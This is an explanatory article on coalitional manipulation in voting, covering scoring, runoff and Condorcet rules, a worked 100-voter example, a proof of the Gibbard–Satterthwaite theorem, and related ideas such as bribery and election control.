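# Voting manipulation by coalitions that misreport their preferences

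## Ballots, voting rules and truthful voting

Coalitional manipulation is a form of strategic voting in which a group of voters casts false rankings while everyone else votes truthfully, and every member of the group prefers the resulting winner to the candidate who would have won with truthful ballots. It is studied in social choice theory, a field that draws on economics, political science, philosophy and mathematics to study how a group can combine its members' preferences into one decision. The field's central result on strategic voting, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, implies that every reasonable rule for choosing among three or more candidates can sometimes be manipulated with false ballots. Rules differ considerably in how often false ballots help the voters who cast them and in how many voters are needed.

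*Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (Durand, 2026) describes the harm of vulnerability to manipulation before and after an election. Beforehand, a group's power to change the result by misreporting its preferences is a weakness in the rule. Afterwards, sincere voters may discover that other ballots would have served them better, and their regret can undermine trust in the outcome.

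### Rankings, profiles and rules

A ranking orders all the candidates from best to worst without ties. It must be consistent, so a voter who puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C. A>B>C means that A is ranked first, B second and C last. There are m! possible rankings of m candidates, which gives six for three candidates, 24 for four and more than 3.6 million for ten. Anyone searching for the most effective ballot therefore has many more rankings to consider as the number of candidates grows.

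A profile P = (P₁, …, Pₙ) lists the rankings of all n voters. A voting rule is a function f that picks one winner, f(P), for every possible profile. This definition allows rules that aren't sensible, such as always electing voter 1's favourite or always electing A. The rules in ordinary use are anonymous, which means the result depends only on how many voters cast each ranking, so a short table of headcounts can stand in for the full profile.

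Some broader definitions of a voting rule allow several tied winners. This complicates the study of manipulation, because a voter's ranking of the candidates may not determine which outcome the voter prefers. A voter who ranks A>B>C, for example, could prefer either an outright win for B or a tie between A and C, depending on how they expect the tie to be broken. *Strategic Manipulation*, a university lecture by Endriss (2011), treats the extension of preferences from single winners to sets of winners as a separate question. The usual solution is to break every tie by a fixed method, such as alphabetical order, so that voters only have to compare single winners. In a five-voter example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, A and B have two first places each and C has one. If the candidate with the most first places wins and ties go to the earlier letter, A wins.

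### Seven rules

Plurality elects the candidate with the most first places, and veto elects the candidate with the fewest last places. With m candidates, the Borda rule gives a candidate m−1 points for each first place, m−2 for each second place and so on down to 0 for a last place, and elects the candidate with the highest total. All three are scoring rules, which give each position a weight, never a larger weight to a lower position, and add up each candidate's weights. Plurality has the weights (1, 0, …, 0), and veto is equivalent to using (1, …, 1, 0).

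The weights determine how much damage one voter can do to a rival. Under plurality, a voter who already ranks A first can do nothing more against B. Under Borda, the same voter can move B from second place to last, which lowers B's score by m−2 points, or eight points when there are ten candidates.

Two further rules eliminate candidates and count the same ballots again. Instant-runoff voting (IRV) removes the candidate with the fewest first places, recounts the ballots without that candidate, and repeats until one candidate is left. It is also called the Hare rule, ranked-choice voting or the alternative vote. Computer scientists often call it STV, although that abbreviation properly covers a family of methods for filling several seats. Plurality with runoff keeps only the two candidates with the most first places and elects the one more voters prefer.

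With three candidates, IRV and plurality with runoff always elect the same winner, because removing the last-placed candidate is the same as keeping the top two. With four, they can elect different winners, as in a 19-voter example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy: seven voters rank A>B>C>D, five B>C>D>A, four D>B>C>A and three C>D>A>B. Under plurality with runoff, A and B advance and A wins by 10 to 9. IRV first removes C, whose three ballots go to D. D then has seven votes to B's five, so B is removed next, and D beats A by 12 to 7.

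The remaining rules use head-to-head comparisons, which count how many voters rank one candidate above another. A candidate who beats every other candidate head-to-head is the Condorcet winner, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who wrote on elections in 1785. Copeland's rule elects the candidate with the most head-to-head wins, counting a tie as a fixed fraction of a win, commonly one half. Maximin finds the smallest number of voters who support each candidate in any head-to-head comparison, and elects the candidate for whom this number is largest.

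Copeland and maximin both elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Under Copeland, a Condorcet winner wins all m−1 pairwise comparisons, while every other candidate loses at least one. Under maximin, a Condorcet winner has the support of more than half the voters even in its worst comparison, while every other candidate has less than half in its comparison with the Condorcet winner.

There may be no Condorcet winner. If three voters rank A>B>C, B>C>A and C>A>B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. When a Condorcet winner does exist, the other five rules can fail to elect that candidate. The encyclopedia's opening example has 21 voters: three rank A>B>C>D, five A>C>B>D, seven B>D>C>A and six C>B>D>A. C beats A by 13 to 8, B by 11 to 10 and D by 14 to 7, so C is the Condorcet winner. Plurality elects A, with eight first places. Borda elects B, with 44 points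 to C's 38. IRV also elects B, after removing D and then C. Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda argued in the eighteenth century over whether a narrow majority like C's should outweigh broader support like B's, and theorists still disagree.

### One election, seven counts

A smaller election shows the rules at work on a single profile. There are 100 voters and three candidates:

| Voters | Ranking |
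|---|---|
| 45 | A>B>C |
| 35 | B>C>A |
| 20 | C>B>A |

Plurality reads only the top of each ballot and elects A, with 45 votes to 35 for B and 20 for C.

Under Borda, a first place is worth two points and a second place one. A gets 45 × 2 = 90 points from the first group and none from the other 55 voters. B gets 45 points from the first group, 70 from the second and 20 from the third, for a total of 135. C gets 35 + 40 = 75, so B wins.

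IRV removes C, who has the fewest first-place votes. The 20 ballots that ranked C first now count for B, and B beats A by 55 to 45.

In head-to-head comparisons, B beats A 55 to 45 and beats C 80 to 20, so B is the Condorcet winner. A loses both of its comparisons, since C also beats A 55 to 45. The full counts are as follows.

| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality (first places) | 45 | 35 | 20 | A |
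| Veto (last places, fewest wins) | 55 | 0 | 45 | B |
| Borda (points) | 90 | 135 | 75 | B |
| IRV (last round) | 45 | 55 | removed | B |
| Plurality with runoff (runoff) | 45 | 55 | removed | B |
| Maximin (worst comparison) | 45 | 55 | 20 | B |
| Copeland (comparisons won) | 0 | 2 | 1 | B |

Plurality is the only rule here that elects A. A majority of 55 voters rank A last, but they split their first places between B and C, and plurality counts only first places.

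### Truthful ballots, and why a voter might not cast one

A ballot is truthful if it states the voter's real ranking of the candidates, and false otherwise. Ballots and preferences can be compared because both are orderings of the candidates, and Endriss calls a voter truthful when the two match. Many authors call a truthful vote "sincere" and a vote chosen for its expected effect "strategic". A ballot can be both, since the truthful ranking is often also the one that serves the voter best. Under plurality only the top place counts, so a false ballot can change the result only if it puts someone other than the voter's favourite first.

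If everyone votes truthfully under plurality in the election above, A wins, and the 20 voters who rank C>B>A get the candidate they like least. None of them can change the result alone, because B trails A by ten votes. But if at least 11 of them voted for B, B would win and all 20 would be better off. The 35 voters who rank B>C>A have a similar reason to vote for C, whom they prefer to A. The 45 supporters of A have no reason to change their votes.

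Endriss uses stylised figures for Florida that follow the same pattern: 49% of voters put Bush first, 40% Gore and 11% Nader, and all of Nader's supporters prefer Gore to Bush. Bush wins on truthful ballots, but Gore would have won with 51% if Nader's supporters had voted for him. Voters do act on this reasoning. According to *The history of voting* on the MacTutor history of mathematics website, many opponents of the Conservatives in a Scottish election in the 1990s, which had four main parties, voted for whichever candidate seemed most likely to beat the Conservative locally. The Conservatives won a reasonable share of the vote but no seats.

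Under other rules, voters may misreport in other ways. Under Borda, a voter may rank a strong rival lower than they really do, but this can elect a candidate they like even less. Suppose some of the 45 voters who rank A>B>C try to help A by reporting A>C>B. Each of them takes a point from B and gives it to C. Once 31 have done so, their least preferred candidate, C, wins with 106 points, against 104 for B and 90 for A. Even all 45 acting together could not have brought B below A's 90 points.

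Borda knew that voters might misreport their preferences, and replied, "My scheme is intended only for honest men", a remark that Lehtinen (2007) takes from a 1958 book by the economist Duncan Black. Lehtinen's paper, *The Borda rule is also intended for dishonest men*, takes a more favourable view of strategic voting. In its computer simulations with 201 voters and three candidates, the candidate with the greatest total utility won more often when voters acted strategically on imperfect information than when all of them were sincere, mainly because strategic ballots let voters show how strongly they felt. These results are a reason not to assume that every false ballot harms the electorate, but they are of little use for judging organised groups, because the simulated voters decide individually.

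### Strategic voting before the 1970s

People knew about voting manipulation long before there was a theory of it. Pliny the Younger described how, in the Roman Senate in AD 105, he tried to gain an advantage by having the senators vote three ways at once instead of in two successive two-way votes. His main opponent responded with a manoeuvre of his own, and the outcome was what it would have been anyway. *Ramon Lull and the Theory of Voting* identifies Pliny's account as the first known discussion of sincere and strategic voting. According to a report quoted by MacTutor, three medieval works on elections with more than two candidates, one of them from 1299, all discuss manipulation. In 1876 Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, complained that one voting procedure made an election more a game of skill than a test of what the electors wanted.

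These remarks concerned particular procedures. The philosopher Michael Dummett and the voting theorist Robin Farquharson made the general claim in a 1961 *Econometrica* paper. In a passage that Salles reproduces in *Michael Dummett on Social Choice and Voting*, they refused to assume that everyone votes sincerely, because they thought it unlikely that any voting procedure exists under which strategic voting can never help anyone. They made this conjecture in passing. The paper's main theorem was about a condition on preferences that guarantees a Condorcet winner.

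Their model was also broader than the later standard one, in which voters care only about who wins. Dummett told Fara and Salles in *An Interview with Michael Dummett* that the 1961 paper let voters have preferences over how the entire vote unfolds. The model could therefore describe someone who wants a candidate elected, but would rather see another candidate win than have the favourite win narrowly.

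Dummett did not try to prove the conjecture because he believed it would be "frightfully difficult". Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved it for all significant voting systems that do not involve chance, and Mark Satterthwaite published an independent proof in 1975. Dummett heard of this only when he was preparing his book *Voting Procedures* (1984). He worked out his own proof before looking at Gibbard's, and told his interviewers that he was extremely annoyed to find he could have done it at any time.

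## The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to voting rules that choose one winner from voters' rankings. If such a rule can elect at least three different candidates, and voters may submit any ranking, then the rule is strategy-proof only if it is dictatorial. Before the theorem, Dummett and Farquharson had only thought it unlikely that any voting procedure is free of strategic voting.

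A voting rule is strategy-proof if no single voter can ever gain by submitting a false ballot. Let f(P) be the winner under profile P, and let f(Pᵢ′, P₋ᵢ) be the winner when voter i submits Pᵢ′ instead of Pᵢ and all other ballots stay the same. Strategy-proofness requires that, for every profile P, every voter i and every ranking Pᵢ′, the new winner is either f(P) or a candidate whom Pᵢ ranks below f(P). A truthful ballot is therefore always at least as good for a voter as any other, however the others vote.

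A rule is dictatorial if one voter, the dictator, always gets their favourite among the candidates who can win. The definition is limited to candidates who can win because a rule might never elect some of the candidates on the ballot. For the same reason, the theorem's condition of three candidates counts only those who win in at least one profile.

Conversely, every dictatorship is strategy-proof, because a dictator gets the best available result by voting truthfully and nobody else's ballot has any effect. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) therefore gives the theorem as an equivalence. All seven rules in the previous section let any candidate win and have no dictator, so with three or more candidates, a single voter can manipulate each of them in some profile.

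### Ballots that are not rankings

Gibbard derived the theorem from a broader result about game forms. A game form is any procedure without chance in which the participants' actions determine the outcome. The actions may be rankings, scores, lists of approved candidates or plans for a whole series of votes. As Vlek (2009) points out in *Allan Gibbard*, a game form does not specify which action is honest, so the idea of a false ballot does not apply. Gibbard instead used dominant strategies, which are actions that serve a participant's preferences at least as well as any other action, whatever the other participants do. A game form is straightforward if every participant has a dominant strategy for every preference they might hold. Gibbard proved that every straightforward game form with at least three possible outcomes has a dictator, a participant who can force any of those outcomes.

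The result for rankings then follows. Under a strategy-proof voting rule, the truthful ballot is always dominant, so the rule is a straightforward game form and some voter can force any possible winner. That voter's truthful ballot must do at least as well as a ballot that forces their favourite possible winner, so it always elects that favourite.

Approval voting, in which each voter approves any number of candidates and the one with the most approvals wins, shows what the broader theorem adds. Suppose a voter prefers A to B and B to C, and ties go to the earlier letter. If the other ballots give A five approvals, B six and C three, the voter should approve only A, which then ties with B and wins. Approving both A and B would elect B. If the other ballots give A two approvals, B five and C six, the voter should approve both A and B, because approving only A would elect C. Both ballots are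 honest, since each approves every candidate above some point in the voter's ranking. But no ballot is best in both situations, so the voter has to guess how the others will vote.

### Strategy-proofness implies monotonicity

Gibbard's original proof relied on Kenneth Arrow's theorem about procedures that turn individual rankings into a collective ranking. With three or more candidates, such a procedure must have a dictator if it respects unanimous preferences and makes the collective order of two candidates depend only on how voters order those two. Gibbard built a collective ranking out of a strategy-proof rule by moving two candidates to the top of every ballot and seeing which of them won. He showed that this ranking meets Arrow's conditions and so has a dictator, who is also a dictator for the rule. In *Social Choice Theory in HOL*, Nipkow (2009) used a computer to check two proofs of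 Arrow's theorem and a derivation of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from them, and discussed gaps in the published literature.

*Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem* (Reny, 2001) gives a direct proof that uses only the definitions. The proof assumes at least three candidates, each of whom can win, and first shows that a strategy-proof rule must be monotonic.

A voting rule is monotonic if a winning candidate A must still win after voters change their ballots without moving A below anyone it was above on any ballot. The other candidates may change order among themselves.

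If a strategy-proof voting rule elects A, it still elects A after voters change their rankings without moving any candidate from below A to above A. To prove this, suppose the ballots change one voter at a time, and the winner first changes from A to another candidate B when one voter replaces the ranking L with L′. L must place A above B, because otherwise a voter whose true ranking is L would gain by reporting L′. No candidate moved from below A to above A, so L′ also places A above B. A voter whose true ranking is L′ would then gain by reporting L, which elects A instead of B. This contradicts strategy-proofness.

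Plurality fails this test in the 100-voter election of the previous section, where A has 45 first places, B has 35 and C has 20. Suppose the 20 voters who rank C>B>A switch one at a time to B>C>A. They rank A last before and after, so a monotonic rule would keep electing A. Under plurality, B ties A after ten switches and A wins the alphabetical tie-break, but the eleventh switch elects B. That switch is a manipulation by a voter who truly ranks C>B>A. The other 99 votes are 45 for A, 45 for B and nine for C, so voting truthfully elects A, while putting B first elects B, whom the voter prefers to A.

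*A Topological Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (2023) gives a short argument that monotonicity also implies strategy-proofness. Suppose a truthful ballot elects A and a false one elects B, whom the voter prefers. Suppose the voter instead submits their true ranking with B moved to the top. Compared with the false ballot, B has not fallen below any candidate, so B must win. Compared with the truthful ballot, A has not fallen below any candidate either, because B was already above A, so A must also win. A and B cannot both win, so a voter cannot gain by misreporting under a monotonic rule.

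### A unanimous favourite wins

For any candidate A, there is by assumption a profile in which A wins. By monotonicity, A still wins after moving to the top of every ballot in that profile. A also still wins after any rearrangement of the candidates below it, because it still ranks above all of them on every ballot. Every profile in which all voters put A first can be reached this way, so a candidate whom everyone puts first always wins.

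A candidate B also cannot win if every voter ranks another candidate C above B. If B did win, every voter could move C to the top of their ballot without changing who is ranked above B, so B would still have to win even though everyone now ranked C first.

The rest of the proof relies heavily on another consequence of monotonicity. Suppose A wins and some voters swap A with a neighbouring candidate B, changing nothing else. The new winner must be A or B. If a third candidate won after the swap, undoing it would not change how any voter ranks that candidate relative to the others, so by monotonicity that candidate would have won before the swap too.

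### From the pivotal voter to the dictator

The proof starts with a profile in which every voter ranks A first and B last, so A wins. We then raise B one place at a time to the top of voter 1's ballot, then voter 2's, and so on. A keeps winning as long as B stays below A on the ballot being changed. When B passes A, the winner either stays A or becomes B. B wins once it tops every ballot, so there is a first voter, the pivotal voter k, whose change makes B win.

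The table gives the profiles that the rest of the proof uses. Dots stand for the remaining candidates.

| Profile | Voters before k | Voter k | Voters after k | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B>A>… | A>B>… | A>…>B | A |
| 2 | B>A>… | B>A>… | A>…>B | B |
| 3 | B>…>A | A>B>… | …>A>B | A |
| 4 | B>…>A | B>A>… | …>A>B | B |
| 5 | …>C>B>A | A>C>B>… | …>C>A>B | A |
| 6 | …>C>B>A | A>C>B>… | …>C>B>A | A |

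Profiles 1 and 2 show the election just before and just after B passes A on voter k's ballot. The aim now is to remove all of A's support except voter k's while keeping A the winner.

Profile 4 is profile 2 with A moved down to last place for the voters before k and to second-last, just above B, for the voters after k. Each ballot still ranks B above the same candidates, so B still wins. Profile 3 differs from profile 4 only in that voter k ranks A above B, so its winner is A or B. If B won in profile 3, B would also win in profile 1, because each ballot ranks B above the same candidates in both profiles. But A wins in profile 1, so A wins in profile 3.

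The next step uses a third candidate, C. Profile 5 rearranges the candidates in profile 3 without changing A's position relative to any other candidate. A is last for the voters before k, first for voter k, and ahead of only B for the voters after k. By monotonicity, A wins. In profile 6 the voters after k swap A and B, so the winner must be A or B. B cannot win because every voter in profile 6 ranks C above B. A therefore wins in profile 6, where voter k ranks A first and everyone else ranks A last.

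In profile 6, voter k ranks A first and every other voter ranks A last. Changing to any other profile in which k ranks A first therefore never moves A below a candidate it was above on any ballot, so by monotonicity A still wins. Thus voter k can always elect A by ranking A first.

A was an arbitrary choice, so every candidate has some voter with this power. The same voter must have it for every candidate, because if one voter could always elect A and a different voter could always elect B, a profile in which each put their own candidate first would have two winners. This single voter is the dictator, which completes the proof.

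### Two candidates

The proof needs the third candidate, C, and the conclusion is false when there are only two possible winners. Under majority rule between A and B, a supporter of A who votes for B can only help B. The same is true of a rule that elects A only if two-thirds of the voters support A, so a strategy-proof rule for two candidates need not treat them equally.

The drawback is that someone has to pick the two candidates. If the voters' ballots determine who reaches the final, the whole procedure again has more than two possible winners and the theorem applies to it. Plurality with runoff, for example, ends with a majority vote between two candidates, but voters can still gain by misreporting their preferences about who should reach that round.

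### Restricted rankings

The proof moves candidates up and down the ballots, so it assumes that every ranking may occur. If all voters' preferences follow a common left-to-right order, as they may when people vote on a tax rate or a legal drinking age, some rules are strategy-proof without a dictator, such as electing the median voter's favourite. This guarantee depends on voters' preferences actually following that order. Not every restriction on rankings allows such rules. *Local Strategy-proofness and Dictatorship* (2025) concerns restricted sets of rankings for which a dictator is unavoidable even if the rule only has to deter misreports close to the truth.

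Payments are another way to restrict preferences. Endriss gives the example of a Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder gets the item and pays the second-highest bid, and no bidder can do better than to bid what the item is worth to them. This works because the auctioneer can assume that everyone prefers to pay less. It requires that participants value the outcomes in money and that the organiser may charge them, which elections do not allow.

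### Random choice

More voting schemes are possible when chance plays a part in the decision. *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard 1977) studies schemes in which the rankings determine each candidate's probability of winning. A ranking alone does not show which of two lotteries a voter prefers, so Gibbard assigned numerical utilities to the candidates. A scheme is manipulable if, for some utilities that fit a voter's true ranking, a false ballot gives that voter a higher expected utility.

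Two schemes pass this test. One draws a ballot at random and elects its top candidate. A voter's ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then the truthful ballot is best. The other draws two candidates at random and uses the ballots to hold a majority vote between them. A false ballot matters only if it reverses the voter's true order of those two candidates, and then it can only help the one the voter likes less. In the 100-voter election, the random ballot elects A with probability 45%, B with 35% and C with 20%. The random pair elects B with probability two-thirds and C with one-third, because B beats both other candidates and C beats A.

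Gibbard proved that every strategy-proof randomized scheme is a probability mixture of schemes that each either depend on a single voter's ballot or confine the result to a fixed pair of candidates. The second kind is flawed because every voter may prefer a third candidate to both members of the pair. If there are at least three candidates and a scheme must never elect one whom every voter ranks below the same other candidate, only mixtures of dictatorships remain. Such a random dictatorship draws a voter according to fixed probabilities and elects that voter's favourite.

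A random dictatorship never elects a compromise candidate who is no voter's first choice. Suppose half the voters value A at 1, B at 0.9 and C at 0, while the other half value C at 1, B at 0.9 and A at 0. Drawing a ballot at random gives each voter an expected utility of 0.5, although electing B would give everyone 0.9. Gibbard showed that if a scheme must never produce a lottery that all voters would exchange for another, the only strategy-proof schemes left are ordinary dictatorships. He considered mixtures of single-voter and two-candidate schemes "grossly defective" for making community decisions. His theorem does not imply this judgement, and someone who cares more about giving every voter an equal chance than about finding a compromise could accept the random ballot.

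Gibbard also found that his result on chance fails if voters may declare themselves indifferent between candidates. Under a serial dictatorship, a dictator who is indifferent between several favourites leaves the choice among them to a second voter, whom Gibbard named the "prime henchman". This is strategy-proof but not a mixture of the two kinds of scheme. He thought this helped little, because a strategy-proof scheme must still behave like one of the mixtures whenever no voter is indifferent. He extended his study of chance to ballots other than rankings in *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (1978).

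### Several winners

The theorem also assumes that the voting rule always picks a single winner. Endriss (2023) observes in *Strategic Manipulation in Voting* that no natural voting rule does this without a tie-break. For example, if two voters each prefer a different one of two candidates, a rule that treats both voters alike and both candidates alike must declare a tie.

A fixed tie-breaking rule ensures a single winner, so the theorem applies again. But Duggan and Schwartz (2000), in *Strategic manipulability without resoluteness or shared beliefs*, argued that this is not enough, because voters often cannot predict how a tie will be broken. For example, the US House of Representatives had to settle the undecided presidential election of 1824, and some voters were more surprised by its choice than others. A voter who cannot predict the final result might be able to manipulate it without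 knowing so.

They therefore let a rule elect a set of tied candidates and adopted a strict test of manipulation. A voter who changes the winning set from X to Y manipulates only if, whatever probabilities the voter assigns to the members of each set, some utilities consistent with the voter's ranking give Y the higher expected utility. Equivalently, either Y contains a candidate the voter prefers to everyone in X, so an optimist would prefer Y, or X contains a candidate the voter likes less than everyone in Y, so a pessimist would prefer Y.

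Even with a test that is so hard to meet, Duggan and Schwartz found that four conditions cannot hold together when there are three or more candidates:

- no voter can ever manipulate;
- every candidate is among the winners in some profile;
- no voter's favourite is always the sole winner;
- there is a single winner whenever all voters submit the same ranking, and also when one of them departs from it only by swapping the top two candidates.

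Endriss uses a version from the mathematician Alan Taylor that replaces the last three conditions. If every candidate is the sole winner in some profile, and neither optimists nor pessimists can ever gain by lying, then there is one voter whose favourite is always among the winners.

Under the rule that elects every candidate whom at least one voter puts first, each voter's favourite is always among the winners, and nobody can manipulate in the sense of the test. But the rule eliminates few candidates, and in the 100-voter election it elects A, B and C. Some further procedure has to choose among them, which may create a new opportunity for manipulation. Suppose the choice is made by a lottery with equal chances, and a voter values A at 1, B at 0.9 and C at 0. If the other voters put only A and C first, a truthful vote for A gives an expected utility of 0.5. A vote for B adds B to the lottery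 and raises the expected utility to about 0.63. The strict test does not count this as manipulation, because the best and worst members of the winning set are the same as before.

### What the theorem leaves open

The proof shows that a rule without a dictator must be open to manipulation in some profile, but not in how many. Under the theorem's definition, a rule that fails in one profile out of a billion is as manipulable as a rule that fails in half of them. Later quantitative versions of the theorem address how common manipulable profiles are.

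The theorem also doesn't show how many voters a manipulation requires in a given election. In the 100-voter election, defeating A under plurality takes eleven voters. A single voter can manipulate plurality only when the leading candidates are tied or nearly tied, which seldom happens in a large electorate. Endriss gives this as a reason for studying coalitions.

The theorem also establishes only that a profitable lie exists, not that any voter knows enough to find it. In the earlier example, the voter who gains by switching from C to B needs to know that A and B are level. However, assuming that voters know less does not automatically remove the incentive to lie. *Stronger Impossibility Results for Strategy-Proof Voting with i.i.d. Beliefs* (2015) gives impossibility results for voters who know only a probability distribution from which each of the other ballots is drawn independently.

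The theorem concerns manipulation by a single voter, but it also applies to coalitions, because a voter who gains by misreporting while everyone else votes truthfully is a coalition of one. Therefore, when all rankings are allowed, no rule with three or more possible winners can be group strategy-proof unless it is a dictatorship. A dictatorship is group strategy-proof because the dictator already gets the best available candidate and so would not join a coalition, and the other voters cannot change the winner even if they all cooperate.

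## What counts as manipulation by a coalition

Voters who cannot change an election result individually can sometimes change it together. Let P be the profile of truthful ballots, f the voting rule, and S a coalition, which can be any set of voters. Suppose the members of S submit new ballots P′ₛ, one per member, while all other voters keep their truthful ballots P₋ₛ. This is a coalitional manipulation if every member of S, by their true ranking, prefers the new winner f(P′ₛ, P₋ₛ) to the truthful winner f(P). At least one of the new ballots must be false, because otherwise the winner would still be f(P).

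In the 100-voter election, 45 voters rank A>B>C, 35 rank B>C>A and 20 rank C>B>A. Under plurality, A wins if everyone votes sincerely. If 11 of C's supporters vote for B instead, B beats A by 46 to 45. All 11 prefer B to A, so they form a manipulating coalition.

### Members who vote truthfully

Not every member has to lie. The other nine supporters of C and all 35 supporters of B also prefer B to A, so they could join the coalition and keep their truthful ballots, bringing it to 55 members. *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation* (Durand, 2025) defines a profile as manipulable if some other profile elects a different winner and every voter whose ballot differs between the two prefers the new winner to the original one. This definition doesn't mention a coalition, but it is equivalent to the one above because truthful members can join or leave without affecting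 the result.

Allowing coalition members to vote truthfully also shortens the search for a manipulation. For each candidate other than the truthful winner, it is enough to check the group of all voters who prefer that candidate to the winner, because members whose votes don't need to change can vote truthfully. With m candidates, there are only m−1 such groups. In the 100-voter plurality election, the group for B has 55 members and can make B win. The group for C consists of the same 55 voters and can make C win if 26 of B's supporters vote for C.

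Under the other six rules B wins, and the groups to check are the 45 voters who prefer A to B and the 20 who prefer C to B. Neither group can succeed under any of these rules. Under IRV, for example, A would lose the last round to either rival by 55 to 45, because all the voters outside A's group rank A last. C would lose to B by 80 to 20, so C's group would need B to be eliminated first. But B has 35 first places from voters outside that group, and C can't have more than 20.

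Some manipulations need a truthful ballot to succeed. *Towards Less Manipulable Voting Systems* (Durand, 2015) describes 25 voters who choose among 26 candidates, A to Z, by veto. All of them like Z best, then Y, and so on down to A. If they vote truthfully, all 25 put A last, the other candidates tie with no last places, and B, everyone's second-worst candidate, wins the tie alphabetically. To elect Z, the voters must give each of the other 25 candidates exactly one last place, which takes 24 different false ballots and one truthful ballot that puts A last. Since all the voters belong to the coalition, nobody is worse off.

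Durand uses the example to argue that manipulation need not harm the community. He blames the rule, which makes voters coordinate a complicated set of lies to get a result they all want. He therefore separates manipulation, the practice of strategic voting, from manipulability, the possibility that it succeeds. A profile is manipulable exactly when truthful voting is not a strong Nash equilibrium, that is, when some group could change its votes and make all its members better off while everyone else still votes truthfully.

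The French presidential election of 2002 is a possible real example. In the first round Jacques Chirac received 19.9% of the vote, Jean-Marie Le Pen 16.9% and Lionel Jospin 16.2%, and Chirac then beat Le Pen with 82.2%. Some polls suggested that Jospin would have beaten any opponent in the second round. If they were right, a majority of voters preferred Jospin to Chirac and could have elected Jospin outright in the first round by all voting for him. The election would then have been manipulable, although this coalition did not act.

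Some authors use a weaker condition, requiring only that at least one member gains and none loses, rather than that every member gains. Both conditions appear in *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026), a benchmark for strategic voting by language models. They are equivalent when rankings have no ties and the rule picks a single winner, because any change of winner then makes each member either better or worse off, so if nobody loses, everybody gains.

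### Coalitions with a target candidate

Computer scientists usually start from a simpler question, which is whether a coalition with a given number of ballots can make a target candidate win when the outsiders' ballots are known. The question comes from Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang, in *When Are Elections with Few Candidates Hard to Manipulate?* This model leaves out the members' own rankings of the candidates. Electing a given candidate in this way is constructive manipulation. In destructive manipulation, the coalition only has to stop a given candidate from winning.

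On this view, we treat the ballots of C's 20 supporters in the plurality election as blank until the coalition fills them in. The outsiders give A 45 votes and B 35, so the coalition can elect A or B but not C, who would get only 20 votes. The members use their rankings only to choose between A and B, and they prefer B.

A coalition may achieve a destructive goal without benefiting from it. When 31 supporters of A rank B last under Borda, for example, they stop B from winning but elect C, whom they like least. This meets the destructive goal against B but is not a coalitional manipulation under the formal definition.

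Conitzer and his co-authors had a practical reason to leave the rankings out. They wanted to know how hard it is to compute a coalition's ballots, and the problem for general preferences is at least as hard as the problem with a target candidate. Suppose every member values one candidate at 1 and all the others at 0. The coalition's only sensible aim is to elect that candidate, so any method that works for all preferences must also solve the constructive problem. Destructive manipulation corresponds in the same way to members who value one candidate at 0 and all the others at 1.

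If it is easy to compute whether a coalition can elect a given candidate, it is also easy to compute whether it can elect someone whom every member prefers to the winner under truthful voting. The coalition checks each candidate who meets this condition, which multiplies the work by at most the number of candidates. A coalition that shares its gains through payments can instead check each candidate who would give its members a higher total utility than the truthful winner.

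Payments allow coalitions that the formal definition excludes. In the plurality election, nine supporters of C and one supporter of A can elect B by 45 to 44 if all ten vote for B, but this leaves the supporter of A worse off. Suppose that each of the nine would pay up to $10 to have B instead of A, and that the supporter of A would need $50 to make up for the change. If the nine together pay the supporter of A $60, all ten are better off.

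The destructive problem is also useful for counting votes. An election officer who collects ballots gradually can stop once the outstanding ballots can no longer prevent the leader from winning. After the first 80 votes of the plurality election, A leads B by 45 to 35, but the officer has to continue because the last 20 voters could still elect B. With the same lead and only nine ballots outstanding, A would be certain to win.

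A definition of manipulation has to specify whether the coalition succeeds if its target only ties for the win. Conitzer and colleagues count a tie as a failure. *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, by Conitzer and Walsh, describes the opposite assumption, that the target wins every tie, as common. The coalition that elects B needs 11 members if ties count as failures and ten if they count as wins. One voter more or less hardly matters in a large election, but Conitzer and Walsh note that the choice of convention can change how hard it is to compute the coalition's ballots.

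If the model doesn't specify the coalition's rankings, its members might elect their target with ballots they would have cast anyway, so Conitzer and Walsh concede that the name "manipulation" is open to debate. In *Coalitional Voting Manipulation*, Bachrach, Elkind and Faliszewski make the more basic criticism that the target-candidate model takes the coalition as given, without explaining how it formed or why it chose that candidate. They find it more natural to suppose that the members first have preferences over all the candidates and then decide to cooperate because the truthful result disappoints them. They still use the target question in their own model of how coalitions form, checking each candidate in turn to find what a coalition can gain.

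### Bribery, election control and the margin of victory

Coalitional manipulation is one of several ways to change the result of an election. Another is bribery, in which someone outside the electorate pays voters to change their ballots. In Bachrach and colleagues' version, each voter has a price, the briber has a budget, and the question is whether the briber can buy enough ballots to elect a chosen candidate. The briber chooses which voters to approach, and those voters need not like the result.

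Which voters a briber should buy depends on what they charge. If all voters in the plurality election charge the same, the cheapest way to elect B is to buy six of A's supporters. Each purchase moves a vote from A to B, so B wins by 41 to 39. But if A's supporters charge three times as much as C's, it is cheaper to buy 11 of C's supporters, and the briber ends up with the same ballots as the coalition. Bachrach and colleagues use this connection to find the most profitable coalition. They set the price at zero for potential members who gain from the new winner, and at the amount of the loss for those who lose.

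*Approximating Electoral Control Problems* (Chavrimootoo, Le and Nguyen, 2026) defines election control as an attempt by the chair, the person or body that conducts the election, to get a preferred result by altering the election's structure. The standard methods are to add, delete or partition candidates or voters. A chair who wanted B to win the plurality election could strike C off the ballot. C's 20 supporters would then vote for B, who would beat A by 55 to 45 with no false ballot and no payment. The survey *Control in Computational Social Choice* (2025) also covers control outside voting, in settings such as the fair division of goods and the matching of participants according to their preferences.

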